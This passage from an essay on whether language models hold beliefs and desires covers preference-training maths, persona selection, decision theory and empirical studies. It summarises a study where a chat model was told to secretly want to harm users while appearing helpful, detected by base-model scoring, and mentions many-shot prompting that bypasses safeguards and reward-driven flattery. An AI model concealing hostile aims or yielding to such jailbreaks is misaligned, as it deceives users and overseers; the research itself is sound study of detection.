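The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent belief about its toy world, though it can imitate authors who do. Andreas's reason for doubting that base models have beliefs is that the text has too many authors for there to be one set of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues instead argue that nothing in pretraining makes a false state defective.

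Real authors have desires as well as beliefs, and Andreas describes how these lead to an intention to communicate something, which in turn leads to an utterance. A language model is trained only on the utterances, but predicting them well requires estimating the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. In an experiment that Andreas cites, a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit's activation classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and holding it at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network generated. Andreas accepts that real models infer their authors' states less cleanly than the network in the encyclopedia experiment did.

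A base model can therefore represent desires without having any, much as a biographer can describe a subject's desires without sharing them. If the model represents a reviewer as wanting to warn other customers, that representation is descriptive, because it helps to predict the rest of the review. This is compatible with the simple proposal that pretraining supplies beliefs and post-training supplies desires. What happens when the network writes the review is harder to reconcile with that proposal.

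### Scoring a text and writing one

People use a language model's probabilities as a forecast when they score a text and as a policy when they generate one. To score a text, they hold it fixed and read off the probability the network gives each token. To generate a text, they run a program that samples the next token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network does the same calculation in both cases. But if a fixed text doesn't fit the probabilities, the error is in the probabilities, whereas a sampled text fits them because they produced it. In this sense the probabilities have both directions of fit, much as Millikan's hen call does.

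Sampling also fixes details that a forecast leaves open. Andreas imagines a model that has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the next word sampled is "sentient", the later probabilities have to fit an author who believes rutabagas are sentient, even though that word was unlikely and the model's earlier predictions didn't assume such an author.

Scoring can reveal information that a model doesn't use when it answers questions. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a chat model a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so in this situation, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave ordinary-looking advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier, and Amram filtered out any answers that revealed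 the instruction.

Amram then used the corresponding base model only to score each answer, once after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user and once after a neutral description. The difference between the two log-probabilities, added up over 30 answers, separated the secretly hostile assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that a random hostile case gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The chat model that had written the answers reached only 0.36 when Amram asked it directly which assistant had written them. When the only output was lists of numbers, the base model's scores distinguished a hidden love of owls from a hidden love of trains, but not a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

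### The reward objective and its optimum

Preference training starts from a reference model, which gives each possible answer y to a request some probability π₀(y). Each answer also has a reward r(y), which usually comes from people's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

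In this model, people choose the answer with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time when the gap is one point and 88 per cent of the time when it is two points.

The training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β setting its strength. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model makes errors that a policy can exploit, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that omitting the penalty would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because the best policy would then put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and the model could write only one thing.

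To find the best policy, write out the divergence and combine the two terms:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) aren't probabilities yet, because they don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a new set of probabilities:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π₁, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π₁)

β log Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π₁. So the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is sometimes called an exponential tilt.

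Suppose people show a model their short stories and ask for its opinion. The reference model replies with criticism 60 per cent of the time, mild praise 30 per cent and strong praise 10 per cent. The raters enjoy praise, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and multiplying the old probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, about 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

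| | Criticism | Mild praise | Strong praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The reference model's 60 per cent might have been an accurate forecast of how often readers criticise stories like these. If so, the new 28 per cent is a bad forecast, and nothing in the objective corrects it towards the true rate. But anyone who knows the rewards and β can recover the old forecast by dividing out the multipliers. Criticism also keeps some probability for any β above zero, however small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any finite set of options to which the reference model gives some probability.

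Real training can lose more of the base model's variety than the formula suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers cases in which the network can't represent the ideal distribution. A small β can then push the network to concentrate on fewer and fewer acceptable answers, even though the penalty was meant to protect that variety.

### Reading the reward back out

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to give the reward in terms of the two models:

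r(y) = β log(π₁(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

With β at 1, the log-ratios in the example are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z, which is 0.77, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Z is the same for every answer to a given request, so we can recover the differences between the rewards without knowing it. The training doesn't depend on the missing constant, because adding five points to the reward of every answer to one request would change neither the answers that people prefer nor the best policy. For the same reason, we can't tell from the log-ratios whether the best answer to one request is better than the best answer to another.

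Direct preference optimisation uses this result to train a model without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers in which people preferred w to l, and puts the log-ratios in place of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The loss has the same form as the one in pretraining, minus the log of the probability of what actually happened, except that what happened is now a person's choice between two answers. During training, then, the model is fitted to a record of people's choices, and only when it answers a request does it act on what it learned from them.

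The result also shows that the place to look for something like a desire is the difference between the finished model and the reference model. That difference encodes the reward, so no separate part of the finished model has to contain it. The same finished model would imply different rewards if it had been trained from a different reference model. For example, if the reference model had given each of the three kinds of reply a probability of one third, mild praise would appear to have the highest reward. This suggests that a policy alone doesn't determine its goals.

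### The same formula as a change of belief

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the best policy as Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The reference model provides the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) represents the evidence, and the trained model provides the revised probabilities.

In the short-story example, we can subtract 2 from each reward, since a constant makes no difference, which makes the rewards −2, −1 and 0. With β at 1, the multipliers are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1, which could be the probabilities that a rater approves of criticism, mild praise and strong praise. Suppose we learn only that the rater approved of a reply. The probability that it was criticism is 0.6 × 0.135 divided by the total for all three kinds, 0.292, which is 0.28. The probabilities for mild and strong praise are 0.38 and 0.34, so all three are the same as before.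 On this reading, the model still predicts text, but now it predicts what the reference model would have written, given that somebody approved of it.

Korbak and colleagues support this view by pointing out that maximising reward without any such divergence makes models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence work well even when they aren't reinforcement learning. They conclude that the usual method succeeds because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They call their account preliminary, and it doesn't explain, for example, why average reward in some experiments rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early, a case the formal result doesn't cover.

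The two readings share the same mathematics, so we can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. But "evidence" is an odd word for the reward. A detective who learns that the shopper bought margarine has discovered a fact. A developer who trains a model as if raters had approved of its next reply doesn't know that they will, and is trying to make the model write replies they will approve of, which is closer to an intention than to a discovery.

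### A belief about who is speaking

The Bayesian reading becomes more informative if the reference model's replies come from a mixture of characters. Suppose a critic gives 80 per cent of the replies and a flatterer gives the other 20 per cent. The critic criticises three times out of four and otherwise gives mild praise, while the flatterer gives mild and strong praise equally often. Together they produce the original probabilities of 0.6 for criticism, 0.3 for mild praise and 0.1 for strong praise. The update with β at 1 raises the flatterer's share to 47 per cent.

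If training has made the flatterer more likely, the model should also become more flattering about business plans, even if every training example concerned a short story. A narrower preference for praising stories needn't have that effect. But the tilt also raises the critic's rate of mild praise from 25 to 48 per cent, so under the formula, only part of the change comes from a shift in who is speaking.

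In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues treat the change of speaker as the main effect of post-training. The base model starts with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Training on a request x with a reply y shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted y. The result is still a distribution over hypotheses, so a conversation can shift it further. This would explain why some users can bypass a model's safeguards by opening with many examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests, since those examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

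One experiment that Marks and colleagues cite fits this picture well. The experimenters trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, so a description had changed how the model acted. Amram ran the scoring experiment as a further test, reasoning that a base model should already contain the ingredients of any character that post-training selects. A base model from a different family, Qwen, could also detect the hidden intentions in the answers, which suggests that the signal isn't specific to one network.

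### Desire or strong expectation

A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent could have a desire that the Assistant not explain such things, or a very strong expectation that the Assistant never does. If the model writes by predicting what the Assistant would write, either one leads to the same refusal, so one might conclude that the desire and the expectation are the same thing. The handshaking robot of active inference is a precedent. Its prediction about its own hand worked as a desire because the robot hardly revised it.

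The descriptions imply different behavior when the model gets new information. If the model learns that the Assistant differs from what it expected, its expectation should change, but a desire about the Assistant need not. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment based on this difference. The experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. About 20,000 documents stated that the chat model Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. If the model merely predicts what Qwen3 would write, it should assert the falsehood when its instructions identify it as Qwen3, but not when they identify it as Claude. If it acts on Qwen3's values using everything it has learned, it should keep telling the truth.

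The model asserted a harmless falsehood about biochemistry more often as Qwen3, but this effect was much smaller when the falsehood was dangerous, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures. When the experimenters put the documents into the conversation instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't assert the falsehood itself. They consider this mostly a negative result for the view that the model is a predictor, though they note that it may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part. The dangerous falsehoods may also have been less plausible. Still, we would expect a smaller effect for them if avoiding harm has some influence of its own.

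Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. The model continued the text with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured whichever result led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

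One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is that the model has learned to expect situations in which things go the way the Assistant prefers. This still describes the model as expecting an outcome, but an expectation about a coin that follows the Assistant's preferences and ignores the odds looks more like wishful thinking than forecasting. Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence against the extreme view that post-trained models are still purely predictive. They also cite studies that found internal features specific to post-trained models. These features were under 1 per cent of the total in one study, and many were connected with behaviour such as refusal.

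### Rewards for truth and predictions of good conduct

The simple proposal also has to account for rewards for being right, like those for mathematics in the Olmo 3 recipe. Such rewards can cover a model's confidence as well as its answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, that the answer was correct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

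p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

This is greatest when q equals p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting the true probability that it is correct.

Damani and colleagues used the combined reward to train a base model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model was right 62 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for a model rewarded for correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. So rewarding correctness alone isn't enough to make a model's confidence accurate and can make it less accurate, since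 a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. These experiments used no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the exponential tilt doesn't describe their results.

The squared difference and the −log q of pretraining are both proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train agents that forecast real events, and proves that, under its assumptions, every policy with the highest possible training reward is also an optimal forecaster. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) contrasts these rewards with learned reward models, which are only proxies for what people want. Training with a proper scoring rule as the reward fits a model's election forecasts to the results, whereas pretraining fits a base model to what people wrote about those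 results. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore puts the model closer to the detective's position than pretraining did.

Prediction training can also teach a model how to behave. Imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers choose the answers because an assistant should answer that way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to teach conduct during pretraining, with the desired character drawn from a constitution of 35 articles on subjects that include dignity, honesty and the use of power. The experimenters then gave the same imitation training to networks with different pretraining, so that they could trace any later differences in behaviour to the pretraining. The loss would change the parameters in the same way whether a transcript of a patient and honest assistant was in the training data because somebody recorded it or because somebody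 wrote it as an example to follow.

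## Whether behaviour alone can separate beliefs from goals

In the short-story example, the finished model would imply different rewards if it had started by giving each kind of reply a probability of one third. To find those rewards, we add β log π₀(y) to each of the original ones. The policy then stays exactly the same, because

exp((r(y) + β log π₀(y)) / β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The one third is the same for every reply, so it disappears when we rescale the results to sum to 1. Any starting probabilities q(y) give the same final probabilities, as long as none is zero and we change the reward to r(y) + β log(π₀(y)/q(y)). Each row below lists the values for criticism, mild praise and strong praise in that order, with β at 1. The first row is the original example.

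| Starting probabilities | Rewards | Finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.51, −0.20, −0.30 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.79, 1.00, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |

In the third row, the model started out expecting strong praise and the raters liked criticism best, the reverse of the original story. In the last row, nobody rewarded anything and the model is only forecasting. We can't tell these four models apart by their replies, however many stories we send them.

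### Any behaviour fits any goal

The same problem arises with people. Someone who buys margarine may want margarine, or may want butter and have misread the label. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask how well this can work when agents make mistakes.

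Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π. Any reward function will fit, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, since the observer already knows what they would do in every situation.

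A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces π.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
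- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any correct explanation becomes a program for π if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no correct explanation can be much simpler than π, and each of the absurd explanations adds only a few lines to π. A realistic explanation has to contain much more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to specify how much this bias contributed to each price.

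We can't use simplicity to determine even whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. For any planner and reward, an equally good explanation combines the opposite reward with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. A chess player who usually wins may love winning and be good at chess, or she may hate winning and be hopeless at getting what she wants.

These results depend on the programming language, though they hold in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments. They note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't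 learn these assumptions from observation alone.

### Rational agents with different beliefs

The natural assumption to add is that the agent is rational and prefers whatever has the highest expected value given its own beliefs and desires. This rules out the self-defeating chess player, but it may still not let us separate the agent's beliefs from its desires.

In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a person assigns both a probability and a desirability to the same propositions, including propositions about what she will do. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

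V(p) = Σ V(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that any preferences that meet certain conditions fit a pair of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the preferences must rank every possible proposition consistently and without sudden jumps, and it must always be possible to divide a proposition further, for instance by adding the result of a coin toss. The preferences must also satisfy Averaging, which requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. The last condition, Impartiality, concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally likely. We join each of them to the same third proposition with "or" and check whether the results are equally desirable. Impartiality requires that the answer be the same whichever third proposition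 we use.

Preferences like these usually fit many pairs. Suppose that V is zero for a proposition that is certain, and that we choose the unit so that some proposition has a desirability of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula for the other pairs:

P′(x) = P(x)(1 + λV(x))

V′(x) = V(x)(1 + λ) / (1 + λV(x))

Here λ can be any number between −1/s and −1/i, where s and i are the upper and lower limits of the person's desirabilities. This range keeps the new probabilities positive. If her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, λ can only be 0 and the original pair is the only one.

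When two propositions exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities, and the products PV add in the same way. The formula preserves both properties because the new probability is P + λPV and the new product is (1 + λ)PV. V′ also rises whenever V does, so the ranking is unchanged.

For example, suppose Ana is planning a picnic and cares only about the weather. She gives rain a probability of 60 per cent and a desirability of −2/3, and sun a probability of 40 per cent and a desirability of 1. With λ = ½, the probability of sun rises to 60 per cent and its desirability stays at 1, while the probability of rain falls to 40 per cent and its desirability to −1.5. Ana's preferences therefore fit equally well with her expecting rain and mildly disliking it, or expecting sun and strongly disliking rain.

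Some of the alternatives involve very strange beliefs. In Abram Demski's *probability is real and value is complex*, a traveller can take a left or a right path and thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). If she starts out equally likely to take either path, the left path has a desirability of 0.25 and the right path −0.25, so she goes left. With λ = −½ she still goes left, but she believes that the chance of being in Left World is 29 per cent if she goes left and 67 per cent if she goes right. Her preferences don't rule out the idea that her choice is evidence about which world she is in. We would normally dismiss that idea because of our view about what sensible people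 believe.

### Why the same prize matters

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory avoids this problem by giving beliefs and desires different objects. Beliefs are about states of the world that a person can't control, such as the weather. Desires are for outcomes, and an act assigns an outcome to each state. Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy six axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities. The utilities, which measure how strongly the person desires each outcome, are then fixed except for a zero point and a unit.

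Savage's proof infers beliefs from choices between bets. If someone can bet on heads or tails for the same prize and chooses heads, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in both cases, so Savage requires that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. He also requires that changing the prize doesn't change which event she would rather bet on.

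Suppose she can win a crate of lemonade by betting on a hot weekend or a cold one. She may bet on the hot weekend, even if she thinks a cold one is more likely, because she would enjoy the lemonade more in hot weather. If the value of a prize can vary with the state, her choices depend only on the product of each state's probability and the prize's value in that state. We could halve the probability of hot weather relative to cold, double the value of everything that happens in hot weather, and predict the same choices. The short-story example had the same problem, since the policy depended only on the product of π₀(y) and exp(r(y)/β).

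Savage's followers can avoid this by describing outcomes more fully, so that "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are different outcomes. But the theorem needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these would include an act that results in drinking lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

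Whether the probabilities are unique also depends on how we assume beliefs and desires combine. Elliott's *Realism and representations in decision theory* shows that other measures of belief, such as one that multiplies all of Savage's probabilities by ten, fit the same preferences if we combine them with utilities by a different rule. Samet and Schmeidler's *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (2022) proposes a compromise between Savage's model and Jeffrey's. The philosopher James Joyce suggests also using a person's judgements of which events are more likely as evidence, along with her preferences, which makes the probabilities unique in Jeffrey's theory too.

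Savage's bets suggest that we can test for beliefs by keeping the facts fixed and changing the stakes. Suppose someone accepts a bet that wins four points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, but refuses the same bet when it wins only two. If she wants to gain points on average, she must think the event has a probability between 20 and 33 per cent. We should get a similar estimate when she makes a medical decision or casts a vote that depends on the same event, even though the best choice may differ. To find out about her goals, we would instead change the facts and see what she keeps trying to achieve.

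The test would also distinguish the four models in the table. If a developer replaced their different rewards with zeros and trained each model again from its original starting point, the models would return to their different starting probabilities. Marks and colleagues' coin experiment was a test of this kind. The coin stayed fair while the tasks that depended on it varied, and the post-trained model's forecast changed with the tasks.

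### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models in a similar way, using 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and assessed whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and answered a question about a particular suspect. In the third, it read about two conditions in a social-science experiment and judged whether the first condition would produce the higher average result.

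Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three of them asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words. Another asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 stated the stakes in three different ways, at four levels each. At one level, for instance, the three versions for a patient were:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
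- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

An agent that maximises its expected payoff should say yes to all three whenever it thinks the probability is above 20 per cent. At the other levels, the threshold was 5, 10 or 33 per cent.

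The analysis gives each case a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents the model's degree of belief. If m is the probability that the model says yes to a question, then

log(m/(1 − m)) = a + b log(z/(1 − z))

Each question has its own a and b. Because b must be positive, a higher z always makes yes more likely. The value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no depends on both a and b. How sharply the model switches from no to yes as z rises depends only on b. The probabilities the model states fix the scale of z.

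Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or used the decisions to predict the other answers. For the strongest models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also explained roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Both measures were much lower for weak models. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't improve the predictions.

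A harder version of the test used answers from two areas and two wordings of the stakes to predict answers in the third area and wording. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models were also more affected by wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than the stated payoffs called for, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion.

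The results are good evidence that capable models use one estimate of a fact for many purposes, as we would expect of a descriptive state. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the remaining answers over 90 per cent as well as all the other answers did together. Asking such a model for its probability therefore works well in these settings.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about goals. Every question concerned an event that either happened or didn't, and the instructions usually supplied the payoffs. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can keep its beliefs separate from goals it is given, which may be easier than keeping them separate from its own. If a model were always too eager to screen patients, the analysis would treat this as a lower threshold and include it in a and b. If the model exaggerated the risk only for patients it especially wanted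 to protect, the exaggeration would affect both its stated probabilities and its decisions, so it would become part of z. A single number can therefore predict all the answers even if the model's values helped determine that number.

### Recovering a world model from competence

Smolin and Wilder measured how consistent the answers were with each other. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied accuracy instead. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that we can recover this model from its policy.

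The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can observe every state and can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent must have at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects must not change over time. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences, and its policy picks a definite action at each point. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem makes no other assumptions about the agent, including how it was built or trained.

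To extract the model, the experimenter gives the agent goals of the form "achieve either this or that", where it can't achieve both. The agent's next action shows which it is pursuing, and a competent agent pursues the one that is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot has to pull open a sticky drawer 50 times. Before starting, it must commit to either "the drawer will stick at most k times" or "the drawer will stick more than k times", and it succeeds if it is right. If it switches from the second option to the first when k reaches about 15, the drawer probably sticks around 30 per cent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

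If an action leads to a particular next state with probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11. Increasing n to 501 reduces it to 0.03. But when P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the true value, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't recover any of these probabilities from an agent that pursues only next-step goals, even if it does so perfectly.

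A simpler version of the procedure recovered world models from trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. Their error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals. This is encouraging for applying the procedure to real systems, including chat models, which also fail at some goals because they refuse them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything.

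The theorem is consistent with the other results because it recovers beliefs only when the goals are known. As Richens and colleagues point out, planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal, and their method uses a policy and a goal to find the world model. An observer needs two of the three to work out the third, but watching an agent provides only the policy. Even for inverse reinforcement learning, the observer may need to see how the agent behaves in several environments.

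The method also recovers how the environment actually works, which may not be how the agent thinks it works. Richens and colleagues show that it can recover the agent's beliefs about the environment instead, if we assume that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. But this assumes that the agent has a world model. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan, or that the world model is a separate part of the system.

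### Is successful prediction enough?

According to interpretationism, a system that acts in all the right ways as if it had beliefs and desires has them. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define it roughly as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

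*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) considers the alternative that a language model merely passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. This view can explain much of what models write, including new sentences, but it less easily explains how a model can invent a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing. Having beliefs, desires and intentions would explain this, and interpretationists can attribute them to the model without saying that it is conscious or intelligent, because on their view even very simple creatures can have beliefs.

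Wilder takes a similar approach in an essay on the psychology of language models, but adds that being predictable isn't enough. We can predict a clock perfectly without mentioning beliefs. Describing a system as having beliefs is useful only if we can work out what it will do from what a reasonably rational agent in its position would believe. Without some standard of rationality, the description would be empty, since any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion about people.

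The non-uniqueness results are a problem for interpretationists even with such a standard. If two rational descriptions of Ana predict her behaviour equally well, the definition implies that she thinks rain more likely than sun and also thinks sun more likely than rain. An interpretationist could say that there is no fact about which she thinks more likely, or could ask her and treat her answer as part of the behaviour to be predicted. The second option seems better, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that it would work for capable language models in simple decisions. It works less well if the system has a reason to mislead us.

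Interpretationists must also say which system has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of a model's beliefs may therefore belong to a particular conversation, although answers from one conversation usually helped predict those in another.

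Critics of interpretationism object that whether a system has beliefs depends on how it produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. Describing the machine as having beliefs and desires would fit its replies very well, but most people would deny that it has any. Hofweber and colleagues similarly distinguish a system that behaves intelligently from one whose behaviour comes from internal states that represent the world. We can learn about something from a system that has no beliefs about it, as when we learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

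An interpretationist could accept that Block's machine has beliefs, or reply that no such machine could exist because there are far too many possible conversations. Neither reply shows that internal organisation is irrelevant to real systems. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. The representation should usually be accurate where we expect the system to be right, fit with related representations, occur across different topics, and help to produce the system's output.

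Examining a network's internals can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open, since two networks with exactly the same policy may compute it in different ways. One might calculate a forecast and then adjust it for what raters like, while the other produces the adjusted probabilities directly.

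## Whether trained norms leak into predictions

If a network calculates a forecast and then adjusts it, the right question might elicit the original forecast, but a network that produces only the adjusted probabilities has no separate forecast to elicit. In the short-story example, the model criticised 60 per cent of stories before preference training and 28 per cent afterwards. Suppose someone asks the finished model how often readers criticise stories like these. If it still answers 60 per cent, the training has changed its behaviour but not its forecast. If its answer is closer to 28 per cent, a norm about how to reply has leaked into a prediction about other people.

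Some researchers have looked for such leaks by comparing a model's predictions before and after post-training. Others ask a post-trained model both what is likely to happen and what should happen.

### People who bluff and retaliate

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good. The other games were a price negotiation and two matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoffs. One of the matrix games was the prisoner's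 dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other.

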